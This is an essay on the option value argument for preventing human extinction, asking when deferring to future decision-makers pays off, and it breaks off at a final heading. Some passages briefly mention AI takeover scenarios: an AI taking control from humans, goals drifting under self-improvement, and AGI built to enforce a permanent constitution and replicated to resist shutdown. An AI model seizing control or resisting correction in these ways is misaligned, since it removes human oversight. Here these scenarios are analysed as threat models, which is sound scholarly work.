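# Conditional deference in the option value argument for preventing human extinction

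## The argument that survival lets wiser people decide later

In moral philosophy, the option value argument is a case for preventing human extinction. Most such arguments start from the belief that humanity's future will probably be good, but this one is for people who doubt it. It holds that nobody has to settle now whether civilisation should go on, because later and better-informed people can decide, provided that humanity survives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Since then, the debate has been mainly among longtermists, who think that the most important effects of present choices lie in the very distant future, and writers whose first concern is to prevent suffering.

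In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows whether humanity's future would be good or bad on the whole. Part of the doubt concerns facts, such as who will hold power and what they will do with it. Part of it concerns values, such as how much happiness, if any, makes up for a given amount of suffering.
2. Extinction is final and survival is not. A civilisation that carries on can still end itself later, or shrink, or refrain from settling space.
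3. Later people will know more than people do now, about ethics as well as about the facts.
4. So it is worth securing survival now, even for someone who suspects that the future will be bad.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, states the contrast in the second step most plainly: the dead cannot decide to bring humanity back, whereas the living can always shut everything down. The finality of extinction needs a small qualification. Earth should remain fit for complex life for some hundreds of millions of years, as Rozendal (2019) notes in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, so another intelligent species might one day build its own civilisation. But nobody could choose that outcome in the light of new information, which is all the argument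 requires.

### A choice that can wait

The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a homeowner has a walnut tree close to her house. If its roots are harmless, keeping the tree is worth £10,000 to her over the years. If they are damaging the foundations, keeping it will cost her £10,000, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Keeping the tree for good has an expected value of 0.4 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 10,000 = −£2,000, compared with zero for felling it today. If these were her only two choices, she should fell it.

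But a surveyor can tell her in a month whether the roots are doing harm, and another month of damage would cost her only £100. If she waits, she has a 40 per cent chance of keeping a harmless tree and a 60 per cent chance of felling a harmful one after losing £100. The expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 100 = £3,940, so she should wait, even though she still thinks she will probably have to fell the tree. Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later. For her it is £5,940, the difference in expected value between keeping the tree with the chance to fell it later and keeping it whatever the surveyor finds.

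All of this depends on what happens after the month. If the surveyor never comes, or if she is too fond of the tree to fell it whatever he finds, waiting has the same value as keeping the tree, −£2,000. Or suppose she goes abroad and leaves the decision to her brother. Deference is leaving a decision to someone else because one expects them to choose better. Hers makes sense only if her brother will read the survey, cares about the foundations and can have the tree cut down. Deference is conditional when it makes sense only if the later decision-maker has the wisdom, the motive and the ability.

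In the case of extinction, humanity's successors take the brother's place. They are whoever controls the future if humanity survives, whether human, descended from humans or artificial. The stopping option is their choice to end civilisation, shrink it or refrain from settling space. Option value is then the expected gain from their being able to stop or limit a future they find to be bad. Some writers use "option value" more broadly, to cover any later change of course.

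Let V be the value of humanity's whole future, positive if the future is good and negative if it is bad, and let extinction now have value zero. If later generations can never choose extinction, survival is worth E[V], the expected value of V. Now suppose instead that they learn V for certain, choose extinction whenever V is negative, and lose nothing by the delay. Every bad future then has value zero, so survival is worth E[max(V, 0)]. The difference between these two amounts is the option value, which in this ideal case equals the entire expected harm of the bad futures. The argument can look so strong because survival is then never worse than extinction, however pessimistic one is about the future.

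A bad future does harm while people are still deliberating, but this harm is a small share of the total if the future is long. Suppose that deliberation takes 500 years, that the future would otherwise last a million, and that a bad future does harm at a steady rate. Then 0.05 per cent of the harm occurs during the wait. For someone who thinks the future will be either good or equally bad, a credence (a degree of belief) of about 0.05 per cent in the good outcome is enough to make waiting better in expectation. The figures are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on successors finding out the truth and always acting on it. Nobody in the debate thinks that either is certain.

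### Whom the argument is for

People who are already confident that the future will be good have enough reason to prevent extinction without the option value argument. The argument matters to people with some credence in a disvalue-focused view, a moral view on which preventing bad things matters much more than creating good ones. Such views are close to what Lukas Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls "downside-focused" views, value systems that in practice mainly recommend making bad things less likely. Most of them concern suffering, but Gloor also includes views on which inequality or thwarted preferences are the main evils. He contrasts them with "upside-focused" views, which give great weight to the prospect of a vast and flourishing civilisation.

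Upside-focused and downside-focused views can disagree sharply about the same future. Gloor describes an astronomically large population in which 99 per cent of individuals are very well off and 1 per cent suffer greatly. Someone with an upside-focused view may judge that future very good and well worth bringing about. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view would consider it a disaster, because 1 per cent is still an enormous number of sufferers. Gloor calls the risk of suffering on that scale an s-risk.

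The same difference leads people to opposite attitudes toward extinction. Gloor reasons that extinction would make space settlement much less likely, along with both the benefits settlers might create and the suffering they might cause. A surviving humanity might also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, but Gloor gives that possibility little weight because the universe looks empty. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the worst outcomes may therefore see little value in work to prevent extinction, or may even consider it harmful.

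But few people are certain of such a view, and those who are unsure can gain from waiting. If further thought supports the disvalue-focused view, successors can act on it, for instance by staying on Earth, and if not, humanity will still be there to have a good future. Gloor considers the argument much overrated, but describes people who thought it settled the matter even for someone with only 1 to 20 per cent credence in upside-focused views. By the arithmetic above, a far smaller credence would be enough if successors were perfect.

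The argument fails for someone who is certain that only bad things count. On that view, V is never above zero, so even a perfect stopping option can at best make survival as good as extinction. The argument therefore depends on some real doubt about values, or at least some chance that survival would prevent more harm than it causes.

### Bostrom and MacAskill

Bostrom reached the argument through moral uncertainty. The 2013 paper is about existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any permanent and drastic failure of Earth's intelligent life to realise its potential. Bostrom grants that such a catastrophe is not bad by definition, since it might forestall a worse one. To show how deep moral uncertainty is, Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who will grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best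 at the time but was in fact dismal.

Present ideas of what is valuable may be confused, and the best outcomes may be ones that nobody can yet imagine. From this Bostrom infers that there is "great option value" in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and to act on it. The aim is a state in which people have far greater knowledge and sounder judgement, are far better at solving global coordination problems, have far more technology and resources, and have not let their values become corrupted. Technology and coordination expand what humanity can do, knowledge lets it foresee the results, and uncorrupted values lead it to want the right ones.

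Bostrom also does not suppose that time alone will bring this about. A civilisation that gained certain technologies before it had the insight and coordination to handle them might be doomed. He compares the present to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot stay where it is and must burn fuel faster to reach a place where it can coast.

Bostrom's claim is in one way broader than the four steps at the start of this section, because steering includes any change of course, not just stopping. Acting on it also requires more than preventing extinction. Bostrom counts a dismally flawed future as an existential catastrophe, so preventing every existential catastrophe includes making sure that humanity does not end up powerful and foolish.

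In the thesis section *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal restates Bostrom's reasoning as an argument about extinction alone. The argument is that people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, so keeping the ability to recognise value and steer towards it has great option value. Preventing extinction keeps that ability, so it has great option value too. Rozendal's central objection is that survival is necessary for a wise use of great power but does not guarantee it. Rozendal also applies a test from asset valuation, in which an option on an asset is worth a lot if nobody knows whether they will need the asset, losing it is irreversible, and the holder will be able to choose later on better information. Rozendal judges that humanity meets the first two conditions fairly well and that the argument is weakest on the third.

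The best-known statement of the claim that the choice will stay open is in William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis (p. 240, quoted by Rozendal). As long as humanity survives, MacAskill wrote, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct" later, or of becoming far fewer, which MacAskill thought more likely. Including the smaller population makes the claim easier to believe, because a civilisation could then use the stopping option without carrying out its own extinction. But "always" is a strong word, and "we" covers both the people who decide today to keep the option open and the different people who would have to use it centuries from now.

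MacAskill returned to the subject in a manuscript called "Human Extinction, Asymmetry, and Option Value". Anthony DiGiovanni summarizes MacAskill's position in a guide to s-risks, which *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes. In this summary, people who are morally uncertain should put off what their current moral views most recommend, even if that is preventing s-risks, and help humanity survive long enough for extensive moral reflection. According to MacAskill, the chance of discovering and acting on priorities they would otherwise have missed outweighs what they lose by taking what looks like the second-best course.

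### Whether to defer

The manuscript appears twice in the research agendas of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophy and economics, each time next to a question about deference. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) asked how far option value gives strong reason to prevent extinction when it is unclear whether the future will be good or bad. They then asked how likely it is that the people who decide what to do with humanity's "cosmic endowment", the resources of space within its reach, will be such that "we would be happy, now, to defer to them".

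Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) reworded the 2019 agenda's question, asking how likely it is that future decision-makers will use the endowment in such a way that current generations would be willing to defer to them. This shifts the question from what the decision-makers are like to what they do. The change is slight but useful, because good people without the power to act would satisfy the 2019 wording but be unable to change a bad future. Both agendas list MacAskill's manuscript as "in preparation", and neither gives an estimate.

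The agendas' question is about a probability, which makes the deference conditional. In 2014, MacAskill presented the option to stop as something that comes with survival. If deference is conditional, survival brings that option only under certain kinds of successor, and the option's value depends on how likely those successors are and on what the future would have been like in their hands anyway.

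One objection to this argument is that successors wise, well-meaning and powerful enough to stop a bad future would seldom have let it turn bad. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), most of the expected harm plausibly lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than people could make today.

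## What future decision-makers must be like for deference to pay

The homeowner with the walnut tree could ask a neighbour to decide in her absence if she doubted that her brother would read the survey. People who prevent extinction can't choose who decides later, because the decision passes to whoever ends up in control. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that if successors will decide worse than people today could, people today should prefer to make the decision themselves.

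Preventing extinction may even tend to leave the decision with the wrong people. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, discusses Trammell's point that a world in need of saving is more likely than others to be uncoordinated, poorly directed or vulnerable. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well run, with a 2 per cent risk of extinction, and half are badly run, with a 20 per cent risk. Then 1 per cent of all worlds are well run and die out, while 10 per cent are badly run and die out. Someone who averts an extinction would therefore save a badly run world ten times out of eleven, although 55 per cent of the worlds that survive without help are well run. These figures are illustrative, and a badly run world might improve in the centuries before anyone has to decide.

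### Values, judgement and will

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider only the decision whether to settle space. They expect that nearly all the beings who might ever live would live in futures with space settlement, so a civilisation that stayed on Earth would avoid nearly all the harm a bad future could do. Successors who foresaw the harm could stay on Earth, or stop spreading if they had already begun. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave out option value in the wider sense, because people with bad values or poor judgement can do harm if they are free to change course in any direction. The freedom to refrain from settling space is much safer, because it would do harm only if successors with moral motives tended to refrain in just those futures that were worth having.

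Successors would choose better than people today only if they had better values, better judgement of what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. Values could plausibly improve, because they have already changed so much. People today find many of their ancestors' moral views disgusting, their ancestors would have felt the same about today's views, and each generation thought its own views were obviously correct. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that people should be less sure of their present values than feels natural. Someone that unsure may prefer the values of thoughtful successors to her own unexamined ones, even if she expects to agree with them only in part.

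Judgement should improve with science, forecasting and perhaps intelligence. Successors might discover whether the universe already contains a great deal of suffering that settlers could relieve. If so, settlement is better than it looks now. Otherwise, they can stay at home. Better judgement can also make up for a difference in values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe someone who cares only about X, while her successors care equally about X, Y and Z. If she could secure 10 units of X by deciding today, and successors know enough to secure 60 units divided evenly among the three, she gets 20 units of X by deferring. This works only when all three can be produced together. If X is less suffering and Y is more life, the decision to settle space may be a choice between them, in which case knowledgeable successors will be better at getting Y at the expense of X.

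Successors might also know what is right and not do it. They might have to give up space settlement despite strong economic incentives, and they would do so for moral reasons only if concern for others made up a large enough part of what they wanted. If they are very rich, they might spend a larger share of their wealth on others, because a person soon runs out of things to buy for herself. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give this argument some weight but doubt that the effect is large enough. They estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A person might want ever more copies of herself, or ever more galaxies. Such desires are a particular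 problem for the stopping option, since nobody can satisfy them by staying on Earth.

Even successors who are better than people today in all these ways might go ahead and settle. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, they would refrain only if they passed a threshold in every one of these respects, and that threshold may be quite high. For example, a civilisation might understand ethics far better than ours and forecast the future accurately, but have leaders who will not give up the profits of settlement. It would spread into space just as an ignorant civilisation would, and its wisdom would add nothing to the value of the option.

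Having to pass every threshold makes success less likely. If successors had an independent one-in-two chance of having each of good enough values, good enough judgement, enough will and enough coordination, they would have all four only one time in sixteen. The chances are probably not independent, because good education and institutions might improve all four together. If the four always came together, the chance of having them all would be one in two. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect successors to meet the conditions in a "not-too-small" fraction of futures, but do not say how large.

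Their conclusion that a little progress does not help is true of a single future in which successors still fall short of the thresholds. It is less clearly true of a decision made today, when nobody knows how high the thresholds are. A small improvement in the institutions that successors inherit might be enough for them to meet the thresholds, so it slightly raises the probability that they will use the option. The threshold is also highest for giving up settlement altogether. Successors who could never agree to that might still agree to settle slowly, or to ban the practices that cause the most suffering, and either would limit the harm.

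### Wiser by whose standard?

Whether successors decide better depends on the standard used to judge them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a person's reflected preferences, the moral preferences she would hold after idealised reflection with full information. Some people might want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others might want to keep most of their present intuitions and only learn more facts, for instance about the nature of consciousness. The standard does not depend on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. MacAskill notes that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. For the option value argument, then, successors are wiser than people today if they are more likely to choose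 what one would choose oneself after reflecting.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare successors' aims with the preferences one would have on reflection, treating both as directions in space. If the two are parallel, successors want exactly what one would want on reflection. If they are opposed, successors value exactly what one would disvalue. Between these extremes, the two may be unrelated, so that successors value things one would be neutral about, and vice versa.

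They expect successors' aims to fall somewhere between parallel to the aims of people today and unrelated to them. Successors who care about moral reflection will have more time for it than people do now, more intelligence, more philosophy to build on and perhaps machines that let them experience what other beings feel. This should bring their aims closer to what people today would want on reflection. Successors who do not care about reflection may drift, but an agent could want so many different things that their aims are very unlikely to end up exactly opposite. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and has no particular dislike of flourishing lives.

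Geometry supports the comparison up to a point. If each thing that an agent might care about is a separate dimension, the agent's aims are a direction in that space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine for two randomly chosen directions is typically about 1/√n in size, so with 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.01, and the directions are almost exactly at right angles. But human aims are not random, because people share an evolutionary history that gave them both sympathy and a desire for revenge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that sadistic and hateful preferences exist, but think that they are a minority and that laws restrain them further. If 5 per cent of a society wanted to hurt some powerless group and the other 95 per cent opposed it, fewer than 5 per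 cent would probably do so.

These points support optimism about the average future more than they support the value of the stopping option. If hardly anyone wants to cause suffering, the future may well be good on the whole, but the option is useful only if successors want to prevent suffering enough to give something up for it. Indifferent successors, whose aims are unrelated to one's reflected preferences, have no reason to stop. They can also do immense harm as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of factory farming, which people developed because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Indifferent successors are nearly as bad as malicious ones for someone who hopes they will end such a practice.

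It is also uncertain whether reflection would make people's moral views converge. Much of today's moral agreement concerns health, wealth and freedom, which, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, are useful for almost any purpose. Two people may both want better hospitals even if one thinks that only pleasure matters and the other thinks that people should get what they want. Once technology can give everyone good health, they will have to choose between a life of undifferentiated bliss and a life full of satisfied ambitions, and each may find the other's ideal close to worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

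Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very advanced AI to help only partly with this. It could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, and run billions of simulated reflections for each person. But people who start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting might still reach different conclusions without having made any mistake. They might also ignore the results of this reflection. Politicians usually pick advisers who agree with them and ask how to carry out their plans, but seldom ask whether their values are wrong. Explaining to someone what she would believe after a million years of thought might be like trying to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

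These doubts apply whether or not there are moral facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are, they will probably strike most people as strange, and people may decline to act on them or even avoid learning them. If there are none, different people may still reach different conclusions after reflection.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future with at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. Using the stopping option requires less agreement, because successors need to agree only that their future is worse than none. But a single disagreement can prevent even this. In Gloor's population, where 1 per cent suffer greatly, suppose each good life counts as 1 and each life of great suffering as −s. The average value of a life is then 0.99 − 0.01s, which is negative when s is greater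 than 99. If two successors agree about all the facts and differ only in that one sets s at 50 and the other at 200, they will disagree about whether to let this future happen.

Past moral progress gives only limited reason to expect that future decision-makers would choose well. Slaves, women and other oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and organising for themselves. As Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do any of this. Future people might also design digital minds that never complain, even if something is badly wrong with their lives. If most of those who suffer in a bad future are beings of this kind, they will not demand that the people with the power to stop their suffering do so.

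Successors may therefore be thoughtful, well informed and sincerely moral, and still accept suffering that someone with a disvalue-focused view would give almost anything to prevent. They might think that a magnificent civilisation is worth the risk of astronomical suffering, that wrongdoers deserve terrible punishment, or that people should be free to do harm. Keeping a choice open for humanity is quite different from keeping it open for one's own older and wiser self. In an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith discusses how readily people's mistrust of AI systems' values extends to other people. Someone may doubt that even a reflective human should be free to reshape the universe at will.

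For this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value is smaller for people with unusual moral views. They mention Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and thinks there may be sentience even in fundamental physics. Tomasik expects that future generations who came to share this concern would probably try to make physics more vivid, which he would oppose. People with very settled moral views also gain less, since successors could improve on their choices only by learning new facts.

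How far someone defers to future people who still disagree with her after reflection depends largely on how much she trusts their reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, recommends some sympathy with the values that later generations reach on reflection, partly for the sake of cooperation and partly because people should be willing to discard judgements that are merely their own quirks. If she agrees, she will defer more widely, because she will take the disagreement as evidence that she was wrong. But if she thinks that preventing extreme suffering is more than a quirk, she will see a civilisation of reflective people who reject her view as another way the future could go badly.

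### Selection for those who want to go on

Future decision-makers' values will depend on how well they reason and on which groups survive and grow. One fear is that competition will gradually remove concern for others. Altruism probably evolved in small tribes because helping others often spread one's own genes. Agents who can calculate exactly when cooperation benefits them need altruism less, so those who care only about their own power might eventually win.

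Brauner and Grosse-Holz counter this with Christiano's argument that competition rewards patience more than selfishness. Altruists who plan for the long term will see that they need power and resources to do good later, and will compete for them as hard as anyone. Carl Shulman adds that altruists who want to fill space with valuable lives would expand only slightly more slowly than rivals who care only about expansion. Tomasik accepts that altruism might survive but doubts that very patient altruists would beat corporations and governments with shorter horizons. He also doubts that humane values will have much more control in the distant future than the little they have now. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that patience can serve any aim, since a miser or a fanatic may save for the future as diligently as a philanthropist.

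The question is still open among people who study what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a talk, "Can Goodness Compete?", in which Carlsmith asked whether anyone could hold out against "Locusts", agents who want to turn all resources into copies of themselves as fast as possible.

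Even if the patient altruists win, they may not be the kind of altruists the option value argument requires. In Christiano's and Shulman's arguments, they survive because they gather resources and spread. Altruists who conclude that nobody should spread drop out of the competition and leave the future to people who reached a different conclusion. Competition can therefore preserve concern for others while removing the people most likely to use the option to stop.

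Every living population descends from individuals who reproduced. A group that decided life contained too much suffering to be worth continuing would leave few descendants, and so would a culture that discouraged having children, however good its reasons. In a civilisation old and powerful enough to settle space, most people will probably believe that existence is worth the suffering it involves, and they would probably believe this even if it were false. They would therefore be biased on the question that people today hope to leave to them.

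The belief could still be true despite the bias, and reflection might correct for the bias. People can act against the pressure to reproduce for generations. American women averaged more than four children until late in the nineteenth century, and families have been much smaller since. Selection may also have distorted judgement in the opposite direction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that animals evolved to feel pain more intensely than pleasure because a single injury can harm an animal's chances of reproducing far more than a single meal can improve them. People who know only bodies of this kind may underestimate how good life could be for minds designed differently. The argument from selection therefore gives no reason to trust the disvalue-focused view over its rivals, but it does give a reason not to treat successors' enthusiasm for survival as independent evidence that survival is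 good.

### The ability to stop

Future people's good values make no difference if those people do not control what happens. In some of the futures that Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider, humanity loses control to an AI whose aims are unrelated to human ones. The AI then becomes humanity's successor and makes any choice about stopping. Initial human control would not rule this out, because an AI that improves itself may face a tradeoff between learning and keeping its original goals, and keeping them may be a disadvantage, especially if it has rivals.

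People could also keep control but lose the ability to change their minds. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant government might use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of the machines that serve as police and army. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI from destruction. The government could periodically start up the original version to check that later versions still had the same goal.

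Lock-in of this kind could build up gradually. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to develop the means to keep it for another twenty, and then for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent permanent rule may therefore come well before permanent rule is possible. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

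MacAskill thinks that if a future dictatorship were locked in, the people living under it would more likely support the dictator than want change and be unable to get it, because someone would have designed them to be supportive. Parents and governments may one day be able to choose the preferences of the next generation, and individuals may be able to fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence could change them. The stopping option might then still be physically available, with nobody left who could come to want it. Long lives would make this worse, since death has always been one of the ways that power passes to new people and new ideas replace old ones. However, a generation could lock in something that keeps the choice open, such as a constitution that requires open debate and forbids irreversible steps. MacAskill thinks the values that persist might include some that contain a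 procedure for their own revision.

Distance would limit future decision-makers more than any constitution could. Settling space, like extinction, would be hard to undo. Suppose a spacecraft leaves the solar system at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, and the people who sent it change their minds a year later. A message travels only slightly faster than the craft, so it would take 999 years to catch up, and by then the craft could have reached any star within 999 light years along its path. The recall would also work only if the settlers, or the AI on board, obeyed it. Sending a question across the Milky Way and getting an answer would take some 200,000 years, which leaves little hope of a common decision.

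The people at home also could not easily force distant settlers to stop. MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems would be much easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely. The option to stop is therefore largely limited to successors who have not yet spread. They must finish their reflection, or at least reach the right conclusion, before anyone leaves.

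Nobody knows how long reflection would take, but its supporters expect it to be slow. The introduction to an interview with MacAskill, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, suggests that humanity might spend hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before it spreads to the stars. But there may not be that much time. MacAskill calculates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond, and he thinks settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

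Countries and companies would also have reasons to hurry. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, the unclaimed resources of the solar system could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company that seized them could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The essay therefore considers delaying widespread space settlement and resource extraction to keep humanity's options open. A delay would give successors time to become wise enough to decide.

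The delay would have to bind everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that in a world without a single overall authority, successors would need some way to prevent every agent from starting to settle space. If 100 groups could each launch a spacecraft, and each had a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them held back would be about 37 per cent. With 1,000 groups, each would have to be 99.99 per cent reliable for that chance to reach about 90 per cent. These figures assume that the groups decide independently. A common moral culture would improve the odds, but the groups most eager to leave are the least likely to share it. If settled systems are easy to defend, a single departure may be enough to defeat the purpose of the delay.

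A world government could prevent such departures, but the power to do so is itself dangerous. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents, and MacAskill notes that a global dictator need never face any. People who seize power over the whole world are also more likely than most to be cruel. So a government strong enough to stop every spacecraft may be one whose judgement about the future nobody should rely on.

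MacAskill thinks two countries could one day make a treaty that AI systems would enforce, if each could verify that the other's military and police machines were built to uphold it. Such a treaty could forbid space settlement for a fixed period while people kept debating whether it was a good idea. Every power capable of settling space would have to join before the first spacecraft left.

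## Why the option is weakest in the worst futures

Great powers that could agree on such a treaty and keep it for centuries would probably also avoid most of the disasters that might make anyone want to stop. This is the main objection to the option value argument. The successors in charge of the worst futures would not stop them, and successors who would stop a bad future seldom create one.

These are different claims. Most fires can happen in houses with smoke alarms even if people with alarms seldom have fires. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses. Cautious people, who all have alarms, live in 950 of them, and each of these houses has a 2 per cent chance of catching fire in a given year. Careless people, who have no alarms, live in the other 50, and each of those houses has a 20 per cent chance. In an average year there will be 19 fires in houses with alarms and 10 in houses without.

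So even if wise successors seldom create bad futures, most bad futures might still be stopped, because that also depends on how common wise successors are. The amount of harm the option prevents also depends on where the worst harm happens. Suppose a fire would do £1,000 of damage in a cautious person's house and £10,000 in a careless person's, and an alarm prevents all of it. The alarms then prevent £19,000 of a possible £119,000 in damage a year, or about 16 per cent, even though they go off in about two-thirds of the fires.

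### How bad futures come about

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor directs the objection at the plan to prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy and the prevention of s-risks to later generations. Under this plan, somebody acts on the downside-focused view only if thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds end up in control, and by then most of the danger has passed. If things go wrong by accident instead, nobody acts on it, because people today have left the matter to successors who either do not care or have no power. The plan therefore follows downside-focused morality, in Gloor's words, "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

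Gloor does not think long and careful reflection is even the most likely outcome. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people can get control, and little of it from people who reflect for years and then choose badly. Gloor's list of what has caused large-scale suffering so far includes indifference (as in factory farming), hatred of other groups (as in the Holocaust), and economic competition that nobody can escape.

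Each of these causes of suffering is also a reason why nobody stops it. People who are indifferent to animals do not close factory farms, and people who hate a minority do not want to spare it. Companies in a race to cut costs might all prefer the race to end, but each would lose out by dropping out first. If suffering in the distant future has similar causes, then whatever makes a future terrible will usually also keep people from improving it.

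In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Winston Oswald-Drummond objects that if the inhabitants of a terrible world were able to stop it and wanted to, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" A civilisation can pause, reflect and change direction only if many things go right, and they are not going right in a civilisation on course for an s-risk. Oswald-Drummond also doubts that successors would reflect and coordinate well even in futures that go fairly well, but the objection does not depend on this doubt.

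A single event might also cause the harm and remove the option, as DiGiovanni points out in the guide that Oswald-Drummond quotes. If settlers spread through space before reflecting together, or if AI systems permanently take power from humans, the people who would have wanted to stop can no longer do so.

One answer to Oswald-Drummond's question is that somebody else may have made the world dystopian. In 1833 the British Parliament, whose members had inherited slavery from earlier generations, voted to abolish it in most of the empire. Good successors might likewise inherit a bad future and end it. But Parliament could abolish slavery only because earlier slaveholders could not make the law permanent. The more easily a future government can lock in its own rule, the less likely it is that good successors will ever inherit a bad future.

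More time to think would not help if the wrong successors were doing the thinking. One reader of Oswald-Drummond's essay imagined AI systems that are about to fill the universe with paperclips but pause to reflect first. The pause would not reassure anyone else, because the systems would be considering whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether they ought to make staples instead.

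### What good successors would do anyway

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider successors who are unselfish enough to give up space settlement for moral reasons. If such people settled space anyway, they would probably do it relatively well. A civilisation that would give up a galaxy rather than fill it with suffering is unlikely to build factory farms on its new planets. They conclude that the option exists only in relatively good futures, where there is less harm for it to prevent.

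Gloor is particularly worried that even people with good intentions could cause a near miss, in which they build an extremely powerful AI that shares almost all of their values. They might, for example, give it a definition of suffering that leaves out some simple digital minds resembling insects. An AI with an arbitrary goal would be just as indifferent to these minds, but an AI with nearly human values is more likely to create them, because humans value sentient life. Gloor thinks the worst near misses might contain more suffering than the average s-risk.

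Near misses are therefore exceptions to the rule that well-meaning successors make good futures. They add little support to the option value argument, though, because these successors would see nothing wrong with a mistake about minds they have decided not to count. The option would help only if they noticed the mistake while they could still correct the AI.

The strength of the objection depends on why a person is unsure about the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz contrast two cases. In the first, she is optimistic about her successors but does not know whether she would accept a strongly disvalue-focused view after reflection. Whether the future is bad then depends mainly on a moral question that her successors can probably answer better than she can, so she gains a lot by leaving the decision to them. In the second, she is unsure because she thinks her successors may well not be altruistic.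 She gains nothing by deferring to them, because nobody would use the option in the futures she fears. Many people have both doubts, and for them the argument works only to the extent that their hesitation comes from the first doubt.

### Where Bostrom's argument fails

Bostrom's argument, as Rozendal restates it, depends on two claims. The first is that humanity's ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it has great option value, and the second is that preventing extinction preserves this ability. Rozendal rejects the first claim, arguing that option value depends on what later people would do with the information they gain.

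The fault could equally lie in the claim about survival, depending on what "ability" means. If it means only the power to change course, survival may well preserve it, but it is worth little if successors would not use it well. If it also includes the judgement and will to use that power well, it is plausibly worth a great deal, but survival does not guarantee it. The argument seems convincing as long as "ability" can have the first meaning in the claim about survival and the second in the claim about value.

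Rozendal then classifies possible successors by whether they could significantly change the course of the future if they wanted to, and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Changing course requires coordination, so successors with highly advanced technology who cannot agree on how to use it count as unable.

| | Would want to change a bad course | Would not want to |
|---|---|---|
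| Able to change course | Option value, but the future is probably good | No option value |
| Unable to change course | No option value | No option value |

Option value exists in only one of the four cases, the one with the least to fear. Rozendal argues that the bad futures people worry about mostly come from successors who are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated. Factory farming today belongs in the top right of the table, since people could end it but most do not want to strongly enough. An arms race belongs in the bottom left if every country would like to stop but none can do so alone.

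Even able and well-motivated successors would seldom need to end their civilisation. Rozendal points out that extinction would be their highest priority only if they could not improve the future much in any other way, and people with enough power and agreement to shut down a civilisation could usually reform it. They would also have good reason to prefer reform. Gloor describes a mostly wonderful future in which one problem makes part of the population suffer. Almost every moral view favours solving that problem and keeping the rest. Only a few views, focused strongly or exclusively on preventing bad things, would consider the future improved if the suffering were ended by preventing the happiness as well.

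The table omits one important condition, that successors know the future is bad. Successors who could change course, and would if they saw a reason, might still spend centuries harming minds that they wrongly believed could not suffer. The option would be very useful to them if they discovered their mistake in time. Such cases are probably uncommon, but they show that the top left of the table can contain terrible futures.

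### The objection as a formula

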